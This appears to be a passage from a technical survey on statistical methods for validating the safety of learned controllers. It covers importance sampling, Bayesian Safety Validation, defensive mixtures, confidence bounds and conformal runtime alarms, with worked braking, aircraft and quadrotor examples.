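This can go badly wrong with the learned controller that releases its brake too early on dry roads. After the first four tests, the Gaussian process had its lowest bound at μ = 0.6, where the car stops in time. A search that continued from there would test μ = 0.6 a thousand times, and the controller would pass every test. The formula would then give a failure probability of at most 0.3%, but on roads with a mean friction of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.06, the controller fails about three times in four.

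A guided search that finds no failure can still be better evidence of safety than the same number of random tests, because it covers conditions where failures seemed likely. How much better depends on how accurate the surrogate's predictions are for untested conditions. The Stanford AI Lab lists how sure one can be after finding no failure as an area that needs more research. A tester can run the guided search first, then draw a separate random sample of a size fixed in advance, and calculate the bound from the random sample alone.

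### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates P from tests that concentrate on failures. The tester draws conditions from a different distribution, q(e), called the proposal, and gives each failure a weight that corrects for this:

P ≈ (1/N)·Σ f(eᵢ)·p(eᵢ)/q(eᵢ)

Suppose 1% of drives are on wet roads, and a controller fails on 1 in 100 of these and never on dry roads, so P is 1 in 10,000. A tester who runs half the tests on wet roads samples them 50 times as often as they occur, so each failure gets a weight of 1/50. In 20,000 tests, about 100 fail. Their weights add up to about 2, and dividing by 20,000 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. The relative error is about 10%, and plain sampling would need a million tests to match it.

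The ideal proposal draws only failures, in proportion to p(e). Every weight would then equal P, so a single test would give its exact value. Testers would need to know all the failures and P itself to construct this proposal, so they have to approximate the proposal instead.

Two older rare-event methods use the safety margin to guide tests toward failure. The cross-entropy method draws tests from p, fits a new distribution to those with the lowest margins, and repeats this with tests from the new distribution until many fail. The last distribution becomes the proposal. Multilevel splitting breaks the rare event into more common steps, such as a margin below 10 m, then below 5 m, then below 2 m, then below zero. At each level, it starts new tests from those with the lowest margins so far. If a tenth of all tests fall below 10 m and a tenth of the tests at each level reach the next, P is 0.1⁴,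 or 1 in 10,000.

Importance sampling becomes harder when conditions change during a test. If the tester draws a new disturbance at each of 100 time steps, the test's weight is the product of 100 ratios. Ratios of 1.1 multiply to about 13,800, and ratios of 0.9 to about 0.00003, so a few tests can dominate the estimate. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, Anthony Corso's 2021 thesis, describes a method that chooses each disturbance according to the current state of the simulation. The method was more efficient than standard importance sampling, but a large state space may limit it.

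### Bayesian Safety Validation

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use a Gaussian process to find the failure region and estimate its probability. The method needs only a pass or a failure from each test. It transforms these results so that the model returns a predicted chance of failure g(e) between 0 and 1, with an uncertainty s(e). Each round t adds three tests:

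| Step | How it chooses e |
|---|---|
| Exploration | highest s(e)·p(e)^(1/(αt)) |
| Boundary refinement | highest [g(e)·(1 − g(e)) + 0.1·s(e)]·p(e)^(1/(αt)) |
| Failure sampling | random draw from the region where g(e) + 0.1·s(e) is at least 0.5, favouring common conditions |

The constant α controls how quickly the influence of p fades. In early rounds, the first two steps tend to select common conditions. As the exponent approaches zero in later rounds, they select conditions from across the whole range. The product g·(1 − g) is largest at g = 0.5, which is the edge of the predicted failure region.

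If the simulator has no randomness, the method computes its final estimate from the surrogate. For two conditions, it evaluates g on a grid of 500 by 500 points, adds up p(e) over the points where g is at least 0.5, and divides by the sum of p(e) over all points. This takes no further simulations, but every error in the surrogate's failure region becomes an error in the estimate. If the simulator is random, the method computes the estimate from the weighted outcomes of the real tests instead.

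Moss and colleagues tried the method on three artificial problems with two conditions and a known P. Plain random sampling found no failure on one of the problems in 252,500 tests. Bayesian Safety Validation came close to the true P within 1,000 tests on all three, and after about 100 on two of them.

To see how much the three steps contribute, they also fitted the same model to 999 tests that ignored earlier results, such as a regular grid or uniformly random points. The full method's relative errors were 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1%, while the best of the four alternatives had errors of 26%, 17% and 0.3%. On the first problem, the alternatives classified about 99% of the range correctly, yet their estimates were off by 26% to 58%. A surrogate can be accurate almost everywhere and still give a poor estimate if its few errors lie where most of the failure probability is.

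The main application is a neural network that finds the runway in camera images as an autonomous aircraft lands. The network is a component of the aircraft rather than a controller, and it fails when it misses the runway. A flight simulator produced the images for glide slopes between 1 and 7 degrees and distances of 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. Of 999 tests, 571 failed. The estimated failure probability was 0.58%, so 999 random tests would have contained about six failures.

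Moss and colleagues could not compare this estimate with a true value. About 17,000 random images would have been enough to check it to within 10%. They stress that the result depends largely on the assumed distribution, here a bell curve centered on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5. In 2023 the method was already supplementing conventional procedures in the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of the aircraft's machine-learning components.

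### A failure region that the surrogate has missed

Suppose that a braking controller fails on very slippery roads and on very dry ones, and that each kind of road has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the failure probability P is 2 in 10,000. The surrogate has found only the slippery roads. Half of the tests drawn from its proposal are on those roads, and the other half are on nearby roads where the car stops.

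Of 1,000 tests, about 500 fail, each with a weight of 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 1 in 10,000, half the true value. The standard error, calculated from the spread of the weighted results, is only 3% of the estimate. Repeating the estimate with new tests gives almost the same number, because every repeat leaves out the dry roads. A tester therefore can't tell from the standard error or the agreement between repeats that the estimate is too low.

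Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if q(e) is above zero wherever failures can occur. Even then, being right on average may not help in practice. Arief and colleagues analyse a single condition x with a standard bell-curve distribution and failures at both ends. If failures occur above 4 and below −4, and the proposal is centred on 4, a draw falls below −4 about once in 1.6 quadrillion tests, and a failure at −4 has a weight of about 26 billion. The average is correct only because of these rare, very large weights. A realistic series of tests will almost certainly miss the failures below −4 and so give about half the true value.

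Their theorem shows that, as failures become rarer, the true relative error in such cases grows exponentially, while the error the tester calculates from the results usually looks moderate. The cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting carry the same risk. The braking controller's margin rises with friction on the roads where it passes, so a method that keeps the lowest-margin tests moves towards slippery roads and away from the failures on dry ones. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) also warns that general-purpose rare-event algorithms can dangerously underestimate P for black-box systems.

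Moss and colleagues' experiments contain a case of this kind. One of their artificial problems, Squares, has two separate failure regions, one less likely than the other. They ran it with 90 tests and different combinations of the three steps:

| Steps used | Share of tests that failed | Relative error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 94% |
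| Failure sampling only | 71% | 22% |
| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 44% | 25% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

The version that found the most failures was far from the best at estimating their probability. Exploration alone found few failures but estimated the probability nearly as well as the full method. Moss and colleagues explain that boundary refinement needs exploration to avoid concentrating on one kind of failure. Squares has only two conditions, and 30 exploratory tests would cover a range with ten conditions far less well.

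### Mixing in tests from the original distribution

A common remedy, called a defensive mixture, is to draw a share α of the tests from the surrogate's proposal and the rest from p. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), so a single test can no longer count billions of times.

The mixture doesn't make the missed region much easier to find. Suppose that half of the 1,000 tests in the braking example come from p. The chance that any of these 500 lands on a very dry road is about 5%. If none does, the estimate is still about half the true value. If one does, it has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 21 in 10,000, ten times the true value. The estimate is correct on average but hardly ever close to the true value. To have a 95% chance of hitting the missed region, the tester needs about 30,000 draws from p, the same as with plain sampling. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for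 Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar mixture to collect training data for robots and makes the related point that reweighting cannot recover scenarios that were never selected.

The mixture also makes the estimate less accurate for failures that the surrogate predicts. In the example, the standard error for the slippery roads rises from about 3% to 5.5%. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) shows that a defensive mixture is never much worse than plain sampling but can be much worse than a good proposal used alone.

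The benefit is that limited weights make a valid upper bound possible. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, note that the usual bounds for counting failures do not apply to weighted tests. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − β,

P ≤ Z + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7·ln(2/β)/(3·(N − 1)·(1 − α))

where Z is the weighted estimate and V is the variance of the weighted results. In the braking example, with 95% confidence and half of the tests from p, the bound is about 1.7%. That is correct, unlike the estimate, but about 87 times the true value. If none of the 500 random tests failed, they would give a tighter bound of 0.6% on their own.

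Weighted bounds are more useful with many tests. Dietrich and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to simulations of a quadrotor with a conventional controller and used it to build the proposal, with α = 0.15. After a million tests, their bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for plain sampling and a true failure rate of about 1.37%. The surrogate had missed some failures, but the tests from p kept the bound valid. With this mixture, the formula gives an average bound of about 1.39% even for a perfect surrogate, so 1.38% is surprisingly good.

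Arief and colleagues instead learn a region meant to contain every failure, place a separate part of the proposal at each of its corners, and estimate the probability of the whole region. This gives an upper bound on P rather than an estimate of P. The bound relies on the assumption that if the controller fails under some conditions, it also fails when each of them becomes more extreme in the same direction. A controller that fails on slippery and dry roads but not in between violates this assumption.

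### Guarantees for learned controllers

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies bounds that don't assume smoothness to learned controllers. It covers the case where a buyer can send observations to a vendor's controller and receive actions, but cannot see inside it. A test counts as a failure if the controller breaks a safety limit or doesn't complete its task. If only safety violations counted, a controller could get a perfect safety record by ending every test immediately.

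Their method runs N independent tests and computes the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the zero-failure bound to any number of failures k. It is the value of P at which k or fewer failures have probability δ. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.47% after one failure and 1.05% after five. The common bell-curve approximation gives 0 ± 0 when there are no failures, so GS and colleagues reject it for safety work. With the paper's example values of 90% confidence and a P of at most 5%, a controller needs 45 tests without a failure, or 77 with one.

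GS and colleagues add noise to the controller's observations and actions, and issue a separate certificate for each noise level. Each certificate covers the average over random starting states and noise at that level, but doesn't cover noise levels between the ones tested. If a tester computes 25 such certificates at 90% confidence, up to 2.5 will be wrong on average, unless each one uses a stricter confidence level.

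Hoeffding's inequality can bound the average reward, because it works for any quantity that lies between two known limits. After 1,000 tests, we can be 95% confident that the true average is below the observed one by at most 3.9% of the range between those limits. Such general bounds are loose for rare events. If 1,000 tests found no failures, Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper limit of 3.9% on the failure rate, instead of 0.3%.

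In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) train a controller on a set of scenarios and then test it on new random ones. If it fails, they add the failures to the training set, continue training, and restart the test from zero. If it passes, they enlarge the region of starting states and repeat. Passing the test guarantees, with 99% confidence, that the controller breaks a limit or falls short of a stated reward in at most 1% of simulated runs. These runs have a fixed length, with starting states drawn uniformly from the region and disturbances drawn from a stated noise model. The paper doesn't give the number of tests, but 459 independent runs without a failure are enough for this guarantee.

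The final controllers passed the test for regions 6.14 times as large as a mathematically proven one on cart-pole, and 224 times as large on a quadrotor. Cart-pole has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve, so both regions are about 57% longer along each axis on average. Four types of controller trained with standard reinforcement learning all failed the test, with violation rates between 2.6% and 54%, although their average rewards in training had levelled off at similar values.

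The guarantee depends heavily on the uniform distribution. In twelve dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies near its surface. An inner region with axes 68% as long contains only 1% of the volume, so a quadrotor could fail from every starting state in it and still meet the guarantee. Such widespread failure is unlikely with a sensible controller, but a real quadrotor that hovers near its target spends much of its time in this inner region.

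Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. An unsafe controller has up to a 1% chance of being accepted on each attempt, so the chance of accepting at least one unsafe controller in 20 attempts is up to 20%. A tester who plans for 20 attempts can keep overall confidence at 99% by requiring 757 passes per attempt instead of 459.

The guarantee also applies only to the simulator used for the tests. The final controllers worked on a real cart-pole and a real quadrotor. Earlier quadrotor controllers had passed the same test for the smaller region but did not complete their course in a second, more detailed simulator. They may have left that region during the flight, and the guarantee does not apply outside it.

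Real trials avoid this problem, but there are usually too few of them to estimate how often rare failures happen. Badithela and colleagues had 60 paired trials in each analysis. Even if 60 real trials produced no failures, we could conclude only that P is at most 4.9%, with 95% confidence.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the ranking of past results to give guarantees. If 1,000 past tests and the next one are all independent draws from the same distribution, each of the 1,001 is equally likely to have the lowest margin, so the chance that the next test's margin falls below all the previous ones is at most 1 in 1,001. This guarantee requires no assumption about ρ(e) or the shape of its distribution.

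This 0.1% is a weaker kind of statement than the earlier bound of 0.3%, even though it is the lower number. It is an average over all the series of 1,000 tests that could have occurred, including those with failures. The 0.3% is an upper limit, with a stated confidence, on the failure probability of the controller under test.

Researchers have mainly used conformal prediction with learned robot controllers to set alarms during operation. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) compute a score while the robot works and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the tester records the highest score in each of M successful runs. With M = 99 and an accepted false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th of these scores in ascending order. A new successful run then triggers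 an alarm with probability at most 5%, provided it comes from the same distribution as the recorded runs. A 5% false-alarm rate requires at least 19 recorded runs.

The guarantee limits false alarms in successful runs. It doesn't limit how often the controller fails or how many failures the alarm misses, so an alarm that never went off would satisfy it.
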